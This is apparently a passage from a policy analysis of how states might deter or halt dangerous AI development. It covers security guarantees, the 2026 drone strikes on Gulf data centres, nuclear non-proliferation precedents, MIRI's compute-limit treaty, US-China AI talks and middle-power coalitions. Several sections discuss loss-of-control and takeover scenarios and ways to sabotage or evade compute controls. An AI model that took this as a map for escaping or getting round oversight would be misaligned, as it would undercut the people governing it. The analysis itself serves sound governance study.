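| US executive order on Qatar (October 2025) | Qatar's territory, sovereignty and critical infrastructure | The United States treats an armed attack as a threat to its own peace and security, and responds with measures that may include force |

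The North Atlantic Treaty would cover a missile strike on Mistral's computers in France or on an American company's data centre there, but not a strike on the same company's data centre in Abu Dhabi. Taiwan's chip plants are the most important sites in the supply chain, but they have one of the weakest commitments in the table. NATO protects the Netherlands, home of the leading maker of chip-printing machines.

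The Qatar order comes closest to covering AI infrastructure, since a large data centre could plausibly count as critical infrastructure. But it is an executive order, not a treaty, so a later president could revoke it without congressional approval.

Cyberattacks are a harder case, and MAIM's threats begin with covert sabotage. NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, with members deciding case by case. In 2021 it added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. The United States and Japan announced in 2019 that a cyberattack could also fall under their security treaty.

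None of these statements sets a threshold. Albania, a NATO member, considered invoking the clause after a 2022 cyberattack on its government systems, which it blamed on Iran, but decided to break off diplomatic relations with Iran instead. An operation that quietly corrupted a training run would probably do less visible harm than the attack on Albania, so an attacker could expect it not to trigger the clause.

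### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran tested some of these commitments in 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing a barrage of drones and missiles at Gulf states, as Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reported.

On 1 March drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes a company statement that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, and water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

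Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments.

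Iran said it had deliberately targeted Amazon. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but didn't disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

Iran then widened its threats. At the end of March its Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta among the American companies they would attack in the region. Reports of another strike on Amazon in Bahrain followed a day later, according to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. In April Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the cluster planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In July, after a ceasefire broke down, the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain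 with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim.

The United States had made weaker promises to its Gulf partners than to its NATO allies. Its agreement with Bahrain required consultation but did not specify a response. In 2024 Washington had named the Emirates a major defence partner, a status that brings closer military cooperation but no public promise to fight.

The US also did not present its military response as punishment for attacks on data centres. It was already at war with Iran when the first drones struck them. After the ceasefire collapsed, US forces bombed Iran for ten nights in a row. The military's stated aim was to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping, according to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026).

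This makes the case a poor test of extended deterrence. Iran was already under heavy bombardment when it struck, so it had little to gain by holding back. The attacks might have happened even if Washington had given the Emirates a firm guarantee, and they don't show that a guarantee would fail in peacetime. The targets were also ordinary cloud facilities. Iran was retaliating for an attack on itself, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop a dangerous AI project.

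The case is better evidence of physical vulnerability. In September 2026, more than six months after the first strikes, one Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The attacker was a state without frontier AI. But Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions, so the attacks harmed the sites much more than the company. A developer with spare computing power elsewhere might recover from sabotage in the same way.

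The host may suffer more lasting harm than the guarantor. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its Abu Dhabi cluster, which would put an estimated $50 billion or more of equipment within 200 miles of Iran. The war has given investors a new risk to price, though it isn't necessarily the reason for the delay.

Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them. This approach doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise, and Huth's finding that deterrence is stronger when an attacker can't win quickly gives it some support. But it conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want AI facilities left open to sabotage, and air defences that protect a bank's records would also protect a forbidden training run.

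### Protecting a project that the guarantor fears

A guarantor may not want its ally's AI project to survive. The United States would have reason to worry about an ally that was close to automating AI research, particularly if that ally took fewer precautions against losing control of its AI systems. A rival's threat to sabotage the project would then serve US interests.

A guarantee could be much weaker if the guarantor would be relieved to see its ally's AI project closed. In Zagare and Kilgour's game, losing the dispute but keeping the ally is worth 2 to the guarantor. If relief raised that value to 5, for example, the guarantor would fight a determined challenger only if the ally were at least 80% likely to leave the alliance, compared with 50% at the original value.

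The ally could lower the figure again by threatening to take its project to the rival power. If the guarantor valued that outcome at −5 instead of 0, it would fight whenever the chance exceeded 40%. A feared project might therefore receive more protection than a harmless one, but only if the ally could plausibly take it to the rival. An ally that depended on American chips and models would find this hard.

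Nuclear history has precedents for a guarantor protecting an ally while opposing its most dangerous project. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to give up their nuclear weapons programmes, using their dependence on American protection as leverage. Both eventually complied. France built its own bomb despite American opposition, partly because it doubted the American guarantee, and remained protected by the North Atlantic Treaty.

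Narang's *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* finds that allies with more precise and institutionalised nuclear guarantees are less likely to seek nuclear weapons of their own. The correlation may not be causal, because guarantors may give their best terms to allies that never wanted them. A similar guarantee for AI would also be less effective at discouraging allies from building their own, because they want advanced AI for their economies as well as their defence, and a promise of protection can't replace the economic benefits.

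A guarantor could promise to protect only an ally's ordinary AI work and require inspections in return. The ally would be protected from mistaken strikes but would lose that protection if it crossed an agreed line. For this to work, the guarantor would have to distinguish ordinary work from work that crossed the line, and the rival would have to believe its findings. The guarantor would also have to avoid using the inspections to hold back an ally whose firms competed with its own.

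Unless a security guarantee explicitly covers an ally's AI project, the guarantor could defend the ally's territory against missiles but overlook a cyberattack on the project. Existing promises allow this, since NATO members decide case by case whether a cyberattack calls for collective defence. Each ally would then have to guess whether the guarantor would welcome the loss of that ally's project.

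## Great powers acting jointly against newcomers

An ally would be in a still weaker position if its guarantor and the rival had already agreed that the ally's project should close. Scholars of international relations call joint management by great powers a condominium when it binds other states without giving them an equal say. In Zagare and Kilgour's game, an ally gets better protection if it can plausibly switch sides. A condominium between the United States and China would remove that option.

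### When other states accept it

Hedley Bull gave the classic account of great-power management in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He thought great powers contribute to international order in two ways. They manage their relations with each other by preserving a balance of power, controlling crises and limiting wars. A hotline between two capitals is an example. They also use their superior strength over other states, whether alone in their own region, through agreed spheres of influence, or together in a concert or condominium. A joint ban on other states' AI projects would be an example of this second way.

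Bull argued that great powers can play this role only if enough other states accept it as legitimate. They therefore avoid spelling out their privileges in full, which would contradict the principle that states are equal. They also have to avoid conspicuously disorderly behaviour, satisfy some demands for just change, and treat strong regional states as partners. Other states may go along with an arrangement that meets these conditions even if it is unfair.

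### Washington, Moscow and China's bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear a nuclear-armed China. The Soviet Union had stopped helping China's nuclear weapons programme in 1959, and American officials expected a Chinese test within a few years. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev played down the danger and did not take up the idea. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the episode in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

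In September 1964, the Johnson administration decided against attacking China's nuclear program alone and unprovoked. It sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but he treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on 16 October.

Five years later, the Soviet Union approached the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked a State Department specialist how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The specialist gave him no encouragement. Historians disagree about how serious the Soviet leaders were, since they may have wanted word to reach Beijing and frighten China into border talks, which opened that October. In 1970 Soviet arms negotiators suggested that the superpowers act together against a third country that planned a "provocative"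 nuclear attack. The Americans declined because they saw this as an alliance against China.

Each superpower had reasons to refuse to join an attack on China. Khrushchev would have been helping capitalists attack a communist state, and by 1969 President Nixon saw China as a possible counterweight to the Soviet Union. Similarly, a player in a truel (a three-way duel) may want the third player alive because it threatens the strongest one. A frontier AI project in France or the Emirates could divide the United States and China in this way, because whichever expected more influence over the project would be less willing to help destroy it.

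The superpowers cooperated against a weaker newcomer in August 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the report, and several Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. Under this pressure South Africa abandoned the test, but it continued its weapons programme and built six bombs in secret.

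### How the superpowers wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on rules than on an attack, but it still took years. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961. However, the United States was considering a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would share, and the Soviet Union would accept no treaty that allowed it. Washington had let the plan drop by the end of 1966, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical draft treaties to a disarmament conference in Geneva.

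The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. All other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Italy and West Germany objected to a permanent treaty, so the original term was 25 years.

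States targeted by the superpowers' nuclear agreements complained of collusion from the start. China denounced the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests as a fraud. In 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, spoke of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow. The Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro later accused the superpowers of trying to freeze the distribution of world power. France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

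### Collusion and its rivals as explanations

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that critics like Kiesinger were largely right. In their theory, each superpower wanted to keep nuclear weapons from the other's clients and could restrain its own by threatening to withdraw protection or aid. But pressuring an ally has drawbacks, so each would do more of it if the other did the same.

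Suppose each superpower has one client that wants a bomb. A superpower loses 3 if it restrains its own client. If a client gets a bomb, its patron loses 1 and the rival superpower loses 6.

| | B restrains its client | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains its client | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A loses 9, B loses 1 |
| A does not | A loses 1, B loses 9 | A loses 7, B loses 7 |

Each superpower loses 2 less by leaving its client alone, whatever the other does. But if both do so, each loses 7, compared with 3 if neither does. They can avoid this outcome if they expect to deal with each other for a long time and can detect cheating. International inspections make cheating easier to detect.

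Coe and Vaynman support the theory with a formal model and the history of the treaty. The superpowers settled the central terms between themselves, with West Germany's position as the main obstacle, and each then pressed its own allies. American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s fits the theory, as does the Soviet Union's insistence that North Korea join the treaty in 1985 in return for power reactors.

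The traditional explanation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in exchange for peaceful technology and eventual disarmament. This does not easily explain why other members have stayed even though the nuclear states have not disarmed. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that the United States had its own strong reasons to stop both friends and enemies from getting nuclear weapons, so it might have restrained its allies without a deal. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) looks at domestic politics and finds that governments that relied on foreign trade and investment were more inclined to forgo the bomb. Many states also wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one.

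Of these explanations, collusion best explains why two enemies submitted the same text. It is less able to explain why Sweden, which was in neither alliance, gave up its own nuclear weapons research. The treaty could attract nearly every state because states had different reasons to join.

A similar deal over AI would be lopsided, because France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Emirates are all partners of the United States, and Washington would do most of the restraining. In the example, if B had no client, A would lose 3 by restraining its own client and only 1 by leaving it alone. China would have to offer something else, such as limits on its own firms' releases. China may also acquire clients. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

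### Near-universal membership and "nuclear apartheid"

The UN counts 191 parties to the NPT, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. How much the treaty contributed to this is uncertain, because the states that least wanted a bomb were the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

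Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't show that states are satisfied with its terms. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He complained that the treaty had permanently divided states, by an accident of timing, into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

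Article VI was supposed to make that division temporary. In their defence, the nuclear states cite the fall in the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and the five recognised nuclear states are all modernising their arsenals. New START expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

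India's case suggests that a country that holds out against nuclear controls can eventually win acceptance. In 2008 the United States persuaded other nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their ban on trade with countries that refuse full inspections. India kept its bombs and regained access to foreign reactors and fuel. A government considering a forbidden AI project might expect the same treatment if it could withstand the early years of pressure.

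### A US-China agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, wants the United States and China to lead a much stricter agreement. Its governance team drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The two countries would form an Executive Council and could later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI.

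The main limits concern the number of computing operations used to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, it needs neither.

The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computation as the agreement's upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but no country, including the United States and China, could train a new frontier model.

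The plan's biggest difference from the NPT is that it would stop superpowers from developing the dangerous technology. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) stresses this contrast with nonproliferation, which only tries to keep the technology from spreading.

Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They expect nearly all states to join for security and access to AI infrastructure. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then possibly economic sanctions and visa bans. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could take other measures to disrupt its project.

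MIRI compares the coalition to a wartime alliance because it thinks some actors want superintelligence too badly for any threat to stop them. The challenger from the first example shows why this is plausible. If winning is worth 1,000 to it, benefits that raise the value of restraint from 40 to 60 would lower the strike probability needed to deter it only from about 97% to 95%. Denying the challenger chips, by contrast, makes its project likely to fail even if nobody attacks. If failure leaves it with 10, as a strike would, it does better to hold back once its chance of success falls below about 3%.

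### Would control of chips and cloud access be enough?

Getting the chance of success that low would be difficult because the United States and China do not control the chip supply by themselves. They would also need Taiwan's chip plants, Dutch machines, and materials and memory from Japan and South Korea. A hold-out could also rent chips abroad instead of buying them, so the coalition would have to police cloud companies everywhere. The United States already has this problem with China, and tightened its rules on chips in other countries in November 2026 because of it.

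Small clusters would be less of a problem at first. If each H100 sustained about 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the threshold for the ban. They would become more of a problem as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years, 16 chips could reach in about nine days the level of ability that takes them two years today.

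Scher and colleagues accept that chip controls alone would not last, so they also want to ban research. That ban would be hardest to enforce in countries that refused to join, because there would be no inspectors there. But testing new algorithms takes computing power, so a hold-out short of chips would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the historical rate. Chip and cloud controls could therefore delay such a state for several years, but not for the decades that the agreement might have to last.

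They believed in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They also warned that limits on training are not enough once somebody has trained a system that is dangerous just to run, or that can automate much AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use existing chips and models, and would need more intrusive inspections.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

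Nobody has adopted anything like MIRI's plan, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. The US and Chinese governments did discuss AI again in 2026, two years after their first official dialogue on it in Geneva. In May, President Trump visited Beijing, where he and President Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability. A few days after the visit, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

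During that visit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" (*Bessent*, 2026). He also talked of establishing American best practices and values and then rolling them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The first aim resembles joint nonproliferation, though against terrorists and criminals, not states. The second would have the US lead, and Beijing has not endorsed it.

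The September summit in Washington produced the clearest written commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, promised another exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not make clear what would count as an incident or what they would have to tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

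In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship but doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace,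 fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

The next day Bessent went into more detail, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the understanding between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. By late November neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so it is best treated as one side's account of a conversation.

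No further AI agreement had been reported by 2 December. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation among the expected topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site. China had announced export controls on some walking and wheeled-legged robots, to begin on 29 December.

### Managing shared risks or policing other states

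None of these published AI commitments binds a third state or provides for joint action against one. In Bull's terms, the two powers are managing their relations with each other. They have been more willing to take joint positions on other countries' nuclear weapons. To Vima (2026) reports that the White House account of the May summit included a joint commitment that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon". According to Commersant, the account also included a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea.

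Public statements may be incomplete, since Kennedy's 1963 instruction to Harriman was secret. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline that June, five years before the NPT opened for signature. Great powers can therefore manage shared risks before they begin joint policing, or while they do it.

The United States still wants to hold back China's AI more than any other country's, and Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Joining other great powers in controlling AI would also harm China politically, because in 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global cooperation organisation.

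### Consent, results and reciprocity

No state has yet faced a joint US-China ban on its AI project, so reactions to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are the best guide to how excluded states would respond. Many governments already want a say in AI governance. In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue open to all member states, and a council of only the US and China would bypass both.

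A treaty cannot normally bind a state that has not consented to it. The NPT formally binds only states that consented, although some signed under pressure. MIRI's plan would violate this principle if members sabotaged the projects of states that refused to join. The UN Security Council could authorise force, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it, and France might have a project of its own to protect. The best argument for acting against hold-outs anyway is that if one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, people elsewhere have not consented to that risk and have some claim to stop it.

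That reply depends on the danger being real, which excluded governments may doubt. They would be asked to accept the judgement of two countries whose companies lead the field and would benefit from fewer competitors. A good record could win them over gradually, as the small number of nuclear powers has helped win support for the NPT. But it would be hard to build such a record for an AI halt, because a decade without superintelligence could mean either that the ban had worked or that nobody could have built superintelligence anyway.

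MIRI's plan is strongest on reciprocity. The United States and China would have to stop training frontier models on the day the agreement took effect, whereas the NPT let the nuclear states keep their weapons and promise to negotiate later. But the two countries would still have the most chips and researchers, and would control changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A state that had given up its own programme would then be far behind. Such a state would have more reason to join if it could vote on when the halt ended and send its own inspectors to American and Chinese data centres.

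## Middle powers as entrants and as enforcers

Nuclear strategists used "Nth country" for the next state to acquire a weapon that a few already had. In AI, the most likely Nth countries are middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and France. MIRI's proposed limits would cover almost any serious project they started, but MAIM's threats might not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten projects that look like imminent dangers to their own survival, and a middle power could spend billions on AI without appearing to pose such a danger.

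### How far behind the candidates are

The table uses figures from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The counts of notable models come from South Korea's science ministry, which relies on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI.

| | Money | Models and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure | 59 notable models in 2025 |
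| China | $12.4 billion of private AI investment in 2025, leaving out much state-directed funding | 35 notable models in 2025 |
| European Union | Up to €10 billion of public money for AI "gigafactories", meant to attract at least €20 billion more | Up to seven large data centres, the first due around mid-2028 |
| Japan | 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a national AI project | A planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips |
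| South Korea | Public support for competing groups of domestic firms | Eight notable models in 2025 and four more in the first half of 2026 |

The EU's €30 billion (about $35 billion) is about 5% of what the five American companies may spend in one year. Spending is an imperfect guide to capability, since China's models are still close to the frontier even though its reported private investment was less than a twenty-third of America's. But the middle powers are also late. Noetra plans a general model for around 2028 and one for robots around 2030.

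Japan's cluster shows that a project can be far above MIRI's limits but far below the frontier. Rubin chips are much faster than H100s, but even at the 10^15 operations a second assumed earlier for an H100, the cluster would pass MIRI's threshold for a ban in about ten hours. In three months it could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, roughly ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. By the time the cluster is running, the leaders will have had years to move further ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that middle powers may never catch up if AI systems start to improve themselves.

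### When an entrant is worth deterring

An entrant is worth deterring if it has a real chance of catching up. Suppose a leading state would lose 1,000 if an entrant reached superintelligence, and 50 by striking the entrant's project. It would strike only if the entrant's chance of success exceeded 5%. If winning is also worth 1,000 to the entrant, it would try if its chance exceeded about 3%. An entrant with a 4% chance would therefore go ahead, and the leading state would not strike.

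If there were ten such entrants and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 34% of the time. Striking all ten would still cost the leading state 500, more than the expected loss of about 335 that it would prevent. If the state could deny chips to each entrant at a cost of 10, the total would be only 100. Cutting off supplies might therefore be worthwhile against many weak entrants even when sabotage is not.

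Middle powers would also have more time to catch up if the United States and China slowed down. Successful deterrence between the two leaders could therefore make a third state's project worth deterring for the first time.

A middle power can matter without catching up to the leaders if it sells what they are trying to withhold. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that the leaders' leverage depends partly on the gap between their best models and the ones anyone can get. A middle power whose model was six months behind the leaders' would narrow that gap for every country it sold to, including countries the United States had cut off.

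Finally, a country can shelter a rival's firms. Since 2022, when Washington first restricted exports of advanced chips to China, data centres in Southeast Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and runs data centres in Malaysia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

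Of these three reasons, only sheltering a rival applies today. Malaysia has no frontier developer, but if the estimate is right, a state that wanted to slow China's AI projects would have to think about data centres there.

### The Vassal's Wager

Middle powers might also try to do the deterring. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) finds that they mostly can't do it alone. It assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development and that AI comes to automate the main bottlenecks in AI research. The state with the best AI researchers, which are now AI systems, then improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. The United States and China race with heavy state support, and the race ends in one of three ways:

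- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else.
- Somebody loses control of a powerful system, and humanity goes extinct or loses power for good.
- A state that is falling behind attacks the leader's project, and the superpowers go to war.

The third outcome is more likely if progress is predictable or easy to observe, because the trailing state can then tell when its last chance has come.

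Some middle powers have limited means of resisting. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or chipmaking equipment, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Others have nuclear weapons, but the paper calls any nuclear red lines they could draw "both hazy and terminal". They would be hazy because AI research passes no visible threshold on the way to superintelligence, and terminal because a nuclear state that carried out its threat could expect its own destruction and has no smaller nuclear step that would do just enough harm. A superpower close to winning might reasonably guess that nobody would start a nuclear war over a training run.

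This leaves what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if that superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects an ally that can no longer resist it.

Those conditions are demanding, but a neutral state faces most of them too. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding loss of control and an 80% chance of avoiding war, which gives a 64% chance of avoiding both. Suppose also that each superpower is equally likely to win, and that the winner respects its own allies' sovereignty with probability 70%, neutral states' with probability 30% and its rival's allies' with probability 10%. A vassal then keeps its sovereignty about 26% of the time and a neutral state about 19%. Under these assumptions, becoming a vassal is the better choice, but it does nothing about the 36% chance of catastrophe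 that both states share, and the case for preventing the race altogether rests on that risk.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that a lead can only grow, which is open to doubt. A state with better AI researchers still has to build power stations and chip factories, and a rival might copy its methods. The paper offers no detailed forecast for the case where progress levels off before AI research is automated. Instead, it lists dangers, including weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence and a loss of diplomatic leverage for middle powers whose economies depend on foreign companies' AI.

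### A coalition to stop the race

A second 2025 paper by the same team proposes a treaty through which middle powers could stop any state from developing superintelligence. It would work alongside a system of inspections and limits such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. MIRI's agreement needs the United States and China from the first day, whereas the middle-power treaty would start without them and is meant to pressure them into joining later.

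Treaty members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a state outside the treaty pursued more dangerous research, members would respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would set out each step in advance, and all members would act together.

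Acting together is a sensible answer to the volunteer's dilemma, since no middle power has to go first and a superpower can't easily punish only one of them. Trade measures are also less vague and less final than nuclear threats, because members can tie them to stated thresholds and tighten them gradually.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over 20% of world output but only about 9% of world population. Adding Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would raise the population share to about 18%. The EU and India alone could narrowly meet both conditions, so India would have unusual influence over whether the treaty took effect.

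As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow too. In the proposal's most optimistic step, a superpower realises that it could isolate its rival by joining. If both superpowers see this, they may stop racing and compete to join. But the same reasoning could lead each superpower to build its own coalition, which would leave two blocs racing.

The other difficulty, which the proposal acknowledges, is timing. A superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may accept even complete economic isolation for a few years. Using the earlier values, if winning is worth 1,000 and an embargo means a loss of 200, a state with a 50% chance of winning would still race.

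### Picking members off one by one

Critics of the treaty have objected that the United States could pressure or entice members to leave one at a time, since it buys their exports, supplies their chips and protects many of them. In an online exchange, a representative of the proposal conceded that this was a good point and that the first version had not addressed it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also argued that governments would be hard to bribe if they truly believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, or that even the best outcome would leave their state under American control. He granted that governments with more superficial motives could be easy to sway.

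The first part of this reply is weaker than the second, because members could leave it to others to impose the penalties, whereas a government that expects extinction has little use for a trade deal. But few governments expect extinction today, and the treaty would have to recruit less convinced ones to reach its thresholds.

A draft US letter already suggests how the pressure would work. The US-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning members that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". As Brookings explains, the immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project that has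 nothing to do with China. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

### Threats, bargains and hedges

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give many states, rather than just two, the means to stop a project. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few remote, monitored sites. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could shut down a site remotely. As a last resort, any state capable of attacking the site could do so.

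The off-switch addresses both the volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse. Suppose there are 20 members, each with an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If any single member could switch it off, the harmless project would be shut down 64% of the time. If shutdown required six votes, the figure would be about 0.03%. If the project were dangerous and each member had an even chance of voting to shut it down, at least six would do so 98% of the time. Voting is also much safer for a government than launching a strike, so members have less reason to free-ride.

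The difficulty is persuading the United States and China to hand over their computing power. Under the proposal, France, Britain and the rest of Europe would press them, first with market restrictions, then with cyberattacks and other sabotage, and in the extreme with missile strikes on data centres. France's nuclear weapons would discourage nuclear retaliation. The smaller steps remove part of the "terminal" problem, but the haziness remains, because European governments would deliberately leave their exact thresholds ambiguous.

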